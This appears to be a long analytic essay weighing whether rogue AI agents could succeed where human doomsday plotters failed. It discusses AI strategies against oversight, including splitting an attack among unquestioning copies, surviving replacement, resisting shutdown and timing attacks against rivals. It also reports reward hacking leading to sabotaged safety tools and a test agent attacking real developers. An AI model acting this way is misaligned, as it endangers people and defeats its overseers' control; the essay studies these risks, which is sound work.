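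Diffusion of responsibility could also make a plot easier. The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* produced more harmful programs without any member wanting to cause harm, because agents kept to their own part of the job. Similarly, ordinary members staffed Aum's weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for. An AI agent might not need copies that share its aims if it can divide an attack into harmless-looking tasks and give them to copies that don't ask what the tasks are for. Poor teamwork makes a complicated attack more likely to fail, but members who attend only to their own tasks are also less likely to report the attack or refuse to take part.

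### Eight billion draws or one?

Correlation also affects how many agents want to do harm. People share cultures and persuade one another, so they aren't fully independent, but one person's wish to kill everyone is weak evidence that their neighbours share it. If a flaw in training gives one copy of a model a harmful aim, every other copy has the same flaw. A billion copies may therefore amount to a single sample of whether an agent turns out harmful, rather than the roughly independent samples that eight billion people provide.

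Suppose each of a billion agents has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to end civilization. The expected number who want this is 1,000, whether or not the agents are independent. But the risk depends on how many of them an attack requires.

| What an attack requires | Chance of having enough willing agents if they are independent | Chance if they are all alike |
|---|---|---|
| One willing agent | almost 100% | 1 in a million |
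| 10,000 willing agents | almost 0 | 1 in a million |

If a single agent could destroy the world, we would be safer with identical copies than with independent agents, some of whom would almost certainly have the motive, but independent agents are safer if an attack needs thousands of willing participants. The human record suggests that ending civilization is too difficult for one person or a small group, so the second case is probably more relevant for agents with human-level ability. People who want to end civilization have always been scattered among billions who don't, whereas a misaligned model could supply all the participants at once.

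The motives of copies aren't perfectly correlated either. A flaw might affect behaviour only in certain situations, so that some copies act on it and others never do. There is also more than one draw, because several developers each have several models. But the number of draws is much closer to the number of models than to the number of copies.

If a billion copies of one model have done no serious harm, that is good evidence that the model behaves well in the situations those copies have met. But it is only one trial of whether developers' training methods produce harmful aims. By the rule of three, even 50 separately trained models without a disaster would leave up to a 6 percent chance that the next model causes one. If the models were trained in similar ways, the trials would also be correlated.

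Shared flaws do give defenders one great advantage. A developer that catches one copy of a model preparing an attack learns something about every other copy, whereas the police who arrested the founders of RISE learned nothing that would have helped anyone find Aum two decades later. The developer can rerun the same situation with the same weights as often as it likes, and it can withdraw the model everywhere it controls. If each of 100,000 misaligned copies had only an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of giving itself away before an attack, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99.99 percent.

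That calculation assumes the copies make their mistakes independently. If they all behaved well until the same signal, there might be no early mistake to catch. A developer also cannot withdraw copies from people who have downloaded the weights. If it uses the same model to watch for misbehaviour, the copies doing the watching may have the same flaw. Finally, somebody has to act on the discovery. In the scenario Karnofsky considers most likely, people catch individual AI systems causing trouble from time to time but keep using AI because it is so profitable.

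## Do speed and freedom from death matter?

Even an AI agent with no copies could work much faster than a human attacker, and it would not grow old. Its speed would give the police less time to find it, and because it would not age, it could wait decades for a good opportunity. How much either advantage matters depends on whether human attackers failed because they ran out of time.

Amodei expects models to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and they would also need no sleep or weekends. A calendar month has about 730 hours, and a full-time employee works about 150 of them. In the same month, an agent at 10 times human speed would do 7,300 hours of human work, or about four working years. At 100 times human speed, it would do a whole career's work, about 40 years.

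Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes lasted about five years. If the work had been only thinking and typing, an AI agent could have done one full-time member's share in four days to five and a half weeks.

### Two projects that took eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete proof that a computer can check step by step. Dozens of AI agents wrote its 13 million lines of code in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher.

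Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that one of them had a five-year grant for it. Kevin Buzzard, who led the human effort, congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The two tasks were not identical, however, because he had been working on a more modern proof.

Going from five years to 11 days is a speedup of about 166 times, but much of that came from having many agents. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of each agent's speed. Together the agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If there were 50 agents, each averaged about 126 tokens a second, about 40 times as fast as people talk. Talking speed is an imperfect measure of thinking speed, and much of the output was code, but the result falls within Amodei's range.

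More agents made the work faster still, though not in proportion to their number. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. That was about nine times as fast as the original, with perhaps 20 times as many agents. The agents also ran on a newer model and had a list of 59 intermediate milestones, along with 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved.

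Programmers have seen similar gains. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a popular set of tools for JavaScript programmers, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimated that a small team would have needed a year. Up to 64 Claude agents working at once finished in 11 days, while he read their output and corrected the process when it went wrong.

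Both jobs suited AI unusually well. The agents had a finished original to follow, either a published proof or a working program. They could also find mistakes quickly, because one team had a proof checker and the other had a test suite with a million checks. Somebody planning to end civilization has no finished example to copy and cannot rehearse the whole plan without giving it away.

The Bun project also slowed down once the agents had finished writing. They started on 4 May and finished the code in 11 days, but Willison (2026) records that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did not adopt the new version until 17 June, 44 days after the start. If a human team had taken a year to write the code and the same 33 days to release it, the agents were about nine times as fast overall, compared with 33 times as fast for the writing alone.

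### What fast thinking cannot hurry

Much of what an attacker has to do takes longer than releasing software. Bacteria take time to grow, suppliers take weeks to deliver equipment, and a government may not respond to a provocation for days. Amodei acknowledges that the physical world and other software may limit how fast a model can act.

Titotal argues that careful thought cannot replace most experiments either. Solving the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for even a few atoms would take more computer memory than there are atoms in the universe. Scientists therefore use approximations and have to run experiments to find out whether they are good enough. On this view, an AI trying to build a new weapon would need a lot of trial and error, which takes time and might attract attention.

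Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much the slow parts matter. If a share *f* of a job becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Suppose a plan would take people ten years, with two years of thinking and eight of physical work. An agent that thought infinitely fast would still need eight years instead of ten, so it would finish only 1.25 times as fast. The table gives the gain for other plans.

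| Share of the plan that is physical work | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

An agent's speed within Amodei's range hardly matters if its plan is mostly physical. Aum's plans were mostly physical because the cult had to build plants, buy equipment and produce the weapons. Its scientists also lacked practical skill, which they could not have gained by thinking faster.

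The law assumes that the amount of physical work is fixed, but an agent that can do 40 working years of thinking every month might find a plan that needs half as many experiments. In the ten-year example, that would cut the physical work to four years and raise the maximum gain to 2.5 times. Some plans also involve very little physical work. Hacking and fraud happen mostly on computers, and so would much of an attempt to trick governments into a war, although the attacker would still have to wait for officials to react.

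Amodei responds to the objection that AI has no body by arguing that it could take control of existing robots, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. These robots and people would let an AI act in the physical world, but they would still work at their usual speed.

Even a small gain in speed could help an attacker avoid the police. In Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's model of the race between plotters and the authorities, working 1.25 times as fast would change the exponent of the distribution of deaths per attack from −1.4 to −1.12. The chance that an attack that kills at least 3,000 people kills at least 8 million would then rise from about 1 in 63,000 to about 1 in 7,000. The model is too crude for these numbers to be reliable, but it is a reason not to dismiss a 25 percent gain in speed.

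### What death does to human plots

Old age did not end any of the known attempts to destroy civilization, so a longer life would not have helped the attackers get further. Even Ted Kaczynski, who had the longest campaign, was only 53 when the FBI caught him.

A limited lifespan may still deter people from starting some plots. Few people would begin a plan that needed 150 years, or wait that long for a government to become careless. An agent that did not age could do both if it stayed hidden and kept the same goal. The human record contains no example of anyone waiting that long.

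Fear of death may stop people from trying at all, but it does not stop the most determined. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 all expected to die, and so did Andreas Lubitz when he crashed his airliner. Aum and RISE meant to survive, but they failed for other reasons. So an attacker without this fear would probably not be much more likely to succeed in any one attempt.

There might be more attempts, though. Fear of death or prison presumably holds back many people with a weaker wish to do harm. An AI agent with a backup elsewhere might lose little if somebody shut it down, so a larger share of AI agents with harmful aims might act on them. Such an agent would still have reason to be cautious if getting caught would ruin its plans.

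Death also limits how long one person can hold power. The economist Bryan Caplan examined this in a book chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts from his draft on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let China return to a more normal life after Mao died. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years, but it fell to a foreign army.

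Caplan thinks a totalitarian state can last only if it solves the problem of succession. It must let future leaders learn from freer countries or fall behind them, but what those leaders learn may weaken their commitment to the regime. Another explanation for milder successors, from a discussion on Econlib, is that a ruthless dictator gets rid of anyone almost as ruthless. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the succession problem and political movement towards a world government, which would have no freer rivals. In a later Econlib post (2008), he estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

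An AI ruler would not need a successor. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years. Digital information can last that long if somebody keeps several copies and corrects errors. The forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares having AI enforce a constitution to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle what the US Constitution means.

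But succession is only one of the things that bring down tyrannies. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also lists war and resistance, and puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent. A commenter on *Forever Leaders*, a forum post about life extension, cites data suggesting that immortal dictators would last only about four years longer on average, because something other than death usually removes dictators. That average includes many insecure rulers, though. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and might have ruled for decades more if they had lived longer.

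These points all concern agents that already have power. A permanent dictatorship would not necessarily end civilization, and neither Aum nor RISE lasted long enough to need a second generation of leaders. Freedom from death would therefore matter much more to an AI that had already taken over a state than to one hiding on a rented server.

### A model may have less time than a person

Today's AI models are far from immortal rulers, because developers replace them within months. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 in May 2026. In September, Anthropic published the Fermat proof, written by a model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, and by November Martin and his colleagues had repeated the proof with an early version of Fable 5.2. Kaczynski's campaign lasted about 17 years, and few models stay in use for even a tenth of that.

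Speed makes up for having little time only when the work can be done on a computer. A misaligned model that expected its developer to replace it in six months could do 24 working years of planning in that time if it worked at 10 times human speed. But it could not finish a plan that would take people five years if 80 percent of the work was physical, because the physical work alone would take four years.

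A model can survive being replaced, because its developer can keep the weights and anyone who has downloaded them can go on running it. An escaped copy might therefore last for years, but it would have lost access to the developer's computers and would face newer, more capable models. A misaligned model might therefore try to give its successor the same aims, for example if its developer used it to help train the next one. The methods that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could preserve the model's goals only if the model, or somebody who shared those goals, controlled the computers that stored them.

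### Would rivals provoke an early attack?

Titotal argues that a misaligned AI would also have to worry about other AIs. Many arguments for AI doom assume that each AI wants to remake the world around one fixed goal. If so, two AIs with different goals would be enemies, because only one could get what it wanted. Even a new version of the same model might be an enemy if its developer had changed its goal slightly. An AI that waits gains knowledge and resources, but it also gives people time to build more rivals.

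In titotal's simple model, an AI has to defeat humanity and then the other AIs, and each AI is equally likely to win the second contest. Its overall chance of success is therefore its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs. Suppose an AI has no rivals yet and a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity, which doubles every year. If the number of AIs grows by half each year, its overall chance after six years is 64 percent divided by 11.4, or 5.6 percent, so it should wait. If the number triples each year, its overall chance after six years is only 0.09 percent, so it would do better to attack at once, even with a 1 percent chance of success.

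In the second case, the AIs with the worst prospects have the most reason to hurry. Titotal expects them to make a series of weak attacks, each prompting people to improve monitoring, tighten regulation and spend more on safety research. AIs might also report one another's plots, since that would win people's trust and remove a competitor. Later attacks would become more difficult, perhaps at a faster rate than AI improved.

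The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a similar conflict in a fictional scenario. Two companies are only a month behind the leading developer, whose best model turns out to be misaligned and resists when the developer tries to shut it down. The scenario is not evidence that this would happen, but it comes from people who take the danger of an AI takeover much more seriously than titotal does.

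The argument depends heavily on the AIs' goals. Titotal doubts that real systems will pursue one fixed goal whatever the consequences. A model that would not resist changes to its goals by its developer would have no reason to attack before an update. One commenter suggested that two rival AIs, one with the goal of making red paperclips and the other blue, could agree to make some of each. Another replied that two AIs could not guarantee peace by signing a contract, just as two superpowers cannot.

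A third commenter accepted that an AI might attack early but denied that this should reassure us. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over now and attacks because it expects more powerful AIs to stop it later. If those later AIs will be misaligned, disaster is coming anyway, and the warning from a failed attack helps only if people act extremely fast. If they will be aligned, things will go well even without a warning, and people could probably have stopped the first AI. In either case, the commenter thought, the early attack should not change how worried we are.

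This reply leaves out a third possibility, that an AI attacks even though it will probably fail. An AI with a 10 percent chance of taking over today has reason to attack if it expects a lower chance later, for example because its developer plans to retire it next month. The models that replace it may also be misaligned but unable to take over for many years, so a failed attack could give people useful evidence while they still had time to act on it.

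The commenter is right, though, that the value of a warning depends on how quickly people respond. Aum's sarin attack in Matsumoto was a warning, but the police did not prevent its attack on the Tokyo subway almost nine months later. AI developers can release several new models in that time. Titotal's argument is therefore most convincing if AI becomes dangerous gradually over many years, and weakest if the next model might succeed where the last one failed.

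Early attacks would also produce a misleading record. The AIs that attacked first would be those that expected rivals to overtake them, while an AI whose prospects were improving quickly would have reason to stay quiet. After a dozen clumsy failures, people might conclude that rogue AIs always fail, although they had counted only the AIs that were under pressure to act early.

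## Which obstacles would stop AI agents as they stopped people?

An AI agent that could copy itself, act quickly and survive for a long time would be a different kind of attacker from a human, but it would have the same target. To end civilization, either would have to overcome eight billion people who live almost everywhere on Earth and would defend themselves, increasingly with AI of their own. If that is hard enough, rogue AI agents might fail as rogue humans did, even if the two have little else in common.

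### How hard is it to kill everyone?

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

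They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and came to these judgements:

| Route | Could an AI kill everyone this way? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Disease | Plausibly, but with great difficulty | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Faster warming from carbon dioxide | No | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
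| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in large enough amounts | The AI would have to evade international monitoring |

Vermeer thinks some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, an attacker would have to kill 99.99994 percent. Killing everyone with greenhouse gases would require an industry producing hundreds of millions of tonnes of them, which no small group could build unnoticed.

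So the hypothesis was a little too strong. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident in any of these scenarios, but that it is not impossible. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
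- the ability to carry on without people, because finishing off the survivors would take more work after society had collapsed

The team thought that an AI without all four would fail, but that somebody could plausibly create one that had them, perhaps unintentionally.

The last requirement is harder for an AI to meet than for a human attacker. Titotal points out that humans can live and wage war without computers or electricity. An AI needs both, and for now people keep them running. An AI that brought down civilization too early would probably bring down its own power supply too. This obstacle will shrink if robots take over the maintenance.

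Dispersal also favors the defenders, because someone trying to cause extinction has to succeed everywhere, whereas a hacker needs only one way in. Suppose 100 isolated communities each have a 5 percent chance of surviving. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. If they all share the same fate, it is 5 percent. An AI that was still active after the collapse and could go after the communities one by one would make the second figure more realistic.

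The evidence that remote communities would be an obstacle comes from calculations like those of Vermeer's team, and from natural plagues that killed enormous numbers of people without ending humanity. This evidence doesn't depend on human attempts to destroy the world. Aum Shinrikyo and RISE failed long before they had to worry about remote communities, so neither group tested this obstacle.

### Taking control first

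Vermeer's team considered only human extinction. A nuclear war that left scattered survivors would not count, but it could well end civilization if recovery was doubtful. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the RAND researchers thought AI could still cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to and gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

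The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month after the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, which points out that the full study is more worrying than Vermeer's summary. RAND considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons and judged two to be serious risks: deceiving the officials who can authorize a launch, and gaining control of the weapons systems. The researchers did not count these as extinction risks because they thought a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

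The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why a very intelligent AI would keep to the three routes in the study. One commenter fairly replied that it should have described another. The Observatory's better objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million people. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

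The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy, because the raid came on the fifth day of an invasion by a much stronger army. Britain did not surrender in 1940 or 1941, even though German bombing killed around 40,000 civilians there, a share of the population several times larger than the Dutch raid killed. People also tend to surrender because they expect to live, so an AI that wanted everybody dead would have to hide its intentions, as Cortés hid his from his allies.

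Still, the Observatory is right that AI agents could take control without first killing everyone. Being spread across the planet protects people only while they can still act for themselves. So if taking control is easy, it is little comfort that killing everyone is hard. How easy it is to take control depends on who else has power.

### A thousand defenders for every attacker

On The Technium, Kevin Kelly responds to the idea that AI could replace a villain's helpers by arguing that society can use the same superhuman systems to identify, block and prevent abuse. He thinks this would continue people's old habit of making a technology harder to misuse as it spreads, as they did by keeping explosives away from homes and as he expects they will with armed drones.

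Titotal imagines a future in which every rogue AI faces 1,000 equally powerful safe ones. Advances in AI would not help the rogue in that world, because its opponents would improve as well.

Vasco Grilo makes the same point more generally. He argues that a rogue agent's chance of gaining control of the world depends mostly on how capable it is relative to other agents, human and AI. He therefore worries about capabilities becoming concentrated in one group, which he considers possible in theory but very unlikely in practice. He guesses that the chance of human extinction is about one in a million per year over the next ten years.

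Grilo's estimate is far below many other forecasts. Vermeer says that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent. Ten percent over 75 years is about 0.14 percent a year, or 1,400 times Grilo's figure, although Grilo was considering only the next decade. He guessed his number rather than calculating it, so it is only as reliable as his reasons for thinking that nobody will get far ahead.

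One of those reasons is specialization. Another forum user gave Grilo a list of eight abilities that would help an AI take over, including strategy, persuasion, cybersecurity, engineering and running large organizations. Grilo replied that no human is among the best at all of them. If the eight were independent, the chance of one worker being in the top 0.1 percent at all of them would be 1 in 10^24. The other user objected that AI models tend to improve at almost everything at once, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Grilo answered that people also get better at nearly everything between the ages of 10 and 20, but still specialize as adults.

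This may be true of a single system, but developers can train copies of one model for different jobs, so a rogue agent could have specialists on its own side.

His claim about relative power is more convincing. If AI systems that protect people are as capable as rogue AI agents, and outnumber them as heavily as ordinary people have always outnumbered rogue humans, the comparison with rogue humans is a good one, even if the agents are far more intelligent than any human. But the human defenders were also protecting themselves, since the police in Tokyo would have died with everyone else if the apocalypse had succeeded. An AI system has no such built-in reason to protect people, so its developers have to train it to do so.

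### How an advantage of 1,000 to 1 could disappear

Economists often model a contest by making each side's chance of winning proportional to its effort. Suppose it takes *a* defending systems to match one attacking system, and that only a share *u* of the 1,000 safe systems are working on defence. Then:

chance that the rogue system wins = *a* / (*a* + 1,000*u*)

As Grilo points out, if everybody's AI becomes ten times as capable, *a* and *u* can stay the same, and so can the result. The figures in the table are invented.

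| Defenders needed to match one attacker (*a*) | Share of safe systems used for defence (*u*) | Chance that the rogue wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 10% | 50% |

Even the first row supports only the weak conclusion, because a 0.1 percent chance adds up over many attempts.

Computer security gives some idea of *a* and *u* in practice. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the view of Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Automated tools do well when success is easy to recognize, as it is in an attack, but defenders often cannot tell whether a measure has worked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a mistaken defensive measure can shut down the network it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to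 weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon says that organizations cannot yet rely on AI agents to defend them.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

When Chismon wrote this in September, defenders still seemed to be keeping up. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI could transform attack and defence within months. Software companies had since released security fixes at a record rate, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

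On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that security teams had designed to test their own defences. They combined it with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC found that these tools worked faster than people and searched more thoroughly, at little cost.

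Japan has the clearest figures. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says companies reported fewer than 200 data breaches a month to the country's privacy regulator from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold in October. The total since April had reached 2,094, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous financial year.

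These numbers are only a rough measure of AI's effect. Experts think AI helped with many of the breaches, but the figures do not separate those from the rest. One attack on a cloud provider can also lead many companies to file reports. But the data exclude banks and telecommunications firms, so the true total may be higher.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on 5 December that campaigns using AI had targeted organizations worldwide, including governments and police forces, since at least October. An executive order requires the agency to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The FBI announced no arrests and did not identify the attackers, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Another federal agency said it had responded to "numerous"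 attacks involving automated AI tools.

The attackers in these reports were people using AI, so the attacks provide no evidence about how often AI agents will set out to do harm. They are a better test of Kelly's reply, because both sides had access to AI. In the short run, this shared access did not keep attack and defence in balance.

But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attackers' tools were also noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier. Familiar defences therefore still worked against AI, at least where people had put them in place.

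Many organizations had not followed good practice, and that matters more when attacks take little effort. Suppose that 95 percent of organizations follow good practice and that it always works. A human gang with time to try 20 organizations should expect to find one that is vulnerable, while an AI tool that tries 10,000 should expect to find 500. The AI tool would therefore do 500 times as much damage against the same defences.

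Even 500 break-ins would be a long way from ending civilization. Most of the reported harm was stolen data, and stealing a power company's records is much easier than shutting down its power stations and keeping them shut. To end civilization, an attacker would have to defeat particular, well-guarded systems or disable a great many others at once, before people could repair them, so it could not simply choose the weakest targets.

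The attackers of 2026 used cheap AI models rather than the best ones. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which the NCSC called "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC's *Cyber chief* had already warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Good practice may therefore not work as well against better models as it did against cheap ones.

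Defenders also benefit from better models. In Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in the previous month. Attackers can't use a flaw once people have installed the fix, so the advantage could eventually move to the defenders. This may take much longer outside computing, because a new vaccine needs factories, deliveries and clinics, while a software fix can reach millions of machines in a day.

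### Resilience

The British findings fit an argument by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on the technology itself. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

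Resilience measures are especially attractive because many of them work against any attacker. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. Each would make it harder for a cult, a government or an AI agent to destroy the world, and none requires trusting an AI to defend it.

If organizations change slowly, they may take longer to give AI control of anything important, which is reassuring, but they will also be slow to strengthen their defences. A criminal can start using a new AI tool the day it appears, while a hospital that wants to defend itself with the same tool has to find the money, test it and train its staff.

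### When the defender is the danger

Titotal's 1,000 safe systems would offer less protection if many of them were copies of the rogue model or came from similar training, because they might share its flaw. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that all 1,000 would help the rogue or do nothing to stop it. The rogue's chance of winning then rises from 0.1 percent to about 2.1 percent, and adding another 1,000 systems with the same flaw would barely reduce it. Using models from several developers should help more, provided the developers have not all made the same mistake.

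Defensive AI systems also need access to whatever they protect. Britain is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents will look for and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. A misaligned agent with a job like this would start with inside access, as coup plotters do and Andreas Lubitz did.

If defenders keep AI agents away from important systems, people may respond too slowly to an attack, but letting the agents act freely may give an attacker the access it needs. The NCSC suggests judging each use by how far its effects reach, how serious, predictable and reversible they are, and how critical the system is. It recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarizing reports for human analysts. That seems sensible, though faster attackers will pressure organizations to move on to riskier uses.

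Developers can cut off an AI agent's model output, a defence no police force has ever had against a cult. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system for stopping a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the speed estimated for the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a model could write about 4,400 tokens in that time, which might be enough to send a harmful command but not to carry out a long plan.

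The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, so the system still depends on people or programs noticing the problem quickly. It also covers only OpenAI's own systems, so it could not have stopped the open models in the autumn attacks, which the attackers could run on their own machines.

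## Is the conduct of AI agents so far a better guide?

A developer needs to cut off its own AI agents only if they misbehave, and the history of rogue humans doesn't help predict how often that will happen. But AI agents now have a record of their own. During 2026 they broke into companies' systems, tried to deceive strangers and got around restrictions meant to contain them.

No AI agent is known to have tried to end civilization, so we can't use their conduct so far to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed. Their conduct is more useful as evidence about motive, where the comparison with people is weakest.

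### Does an AI agent need a motive to do great harm?

Pinker, who took the other side of Rees's bet, thinks that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is. He argues that humans compete for power because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Engineers design AI systems, so even a very intelligent one need not seek power. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in *AI and Society* in 2025 that human malice is the greater danger.

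Huemer's view fits the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, which people carried out with AI tools. Pinker is also right that intelligence doesn't imply a wish to dominate. But an agent can do enormous harm without hating anyone or valuing power for its own sake. The hunters who exterminated the mammoths wanted meat. An AI agent with a harmless goal may have a reason to acquire money and computers, because they make the goal easier to reach, and to resist being switched off, because it would then fail. If it acts on those reasons, people may suffer as a side effect.

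The comparison with terrorists fails because what matters for AI agents is how many would do something catastrophic if it helped with their task and nobody stopped them. That share could be tiny or it could be most of them, and the rarity of people who want to kill everyone is no evidence either way.

Vermeer's team at RAND concluded, however, that extinction could not happen by accident in any of the scenarios it studied. To cause extinction, an agent that was only trying to finish a task would have to keep going while people objected, fought back and died. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether agents stop when they have good reason to think they are hurting people, which researchers can test.

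### The fear that models learn to cheat

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, fears that models are learning to game their grading instead of to help people. Developers train models partly by scoring their work on tasks and adjusting them so that whatever earned a high score becomes more common, including cheating if that is what scored well. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported.

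Models do cheat. In July 2026 Britain's AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Some evidence also suggests that cheating can lead to worse behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

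Fooling a grader is very different from taking over the world. The usual argument connecting them is that a model trained to get high scores could guarantee them by taking control from the people who assign them. But a model might instead learn simple tricks that work on particular tests, without any wider goal. The experiment makes the first possibility harder to dismiss, but it does not show that a model would pursue high scores by any means.

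Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, estimated in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within the next decade. That is slightly more than 1 percent a year, or about 10,000 times Vasco Grilo's guess for human extinction over a similar period. The two estimates are too far apart to have been read directly from the same data.

Vermeer says this is because they have no such data. The columnist Michael Hiltzik quotes him in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) as calling these predictions "prophecies", each of which depends on untestable assumptions about how extinction would happen. This is a fair criticism of both Hubinger's figure and Grilo's, which are the expectations of two informed people and not base rates. Their expectations are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the conduct of actual agents is better evidence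 of what agents will do.

### What agents did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff contained the problem within about an hour. AISI had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet.

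Nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offered only to invited organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code and that AISI found no resulting harm.

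AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) adds that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

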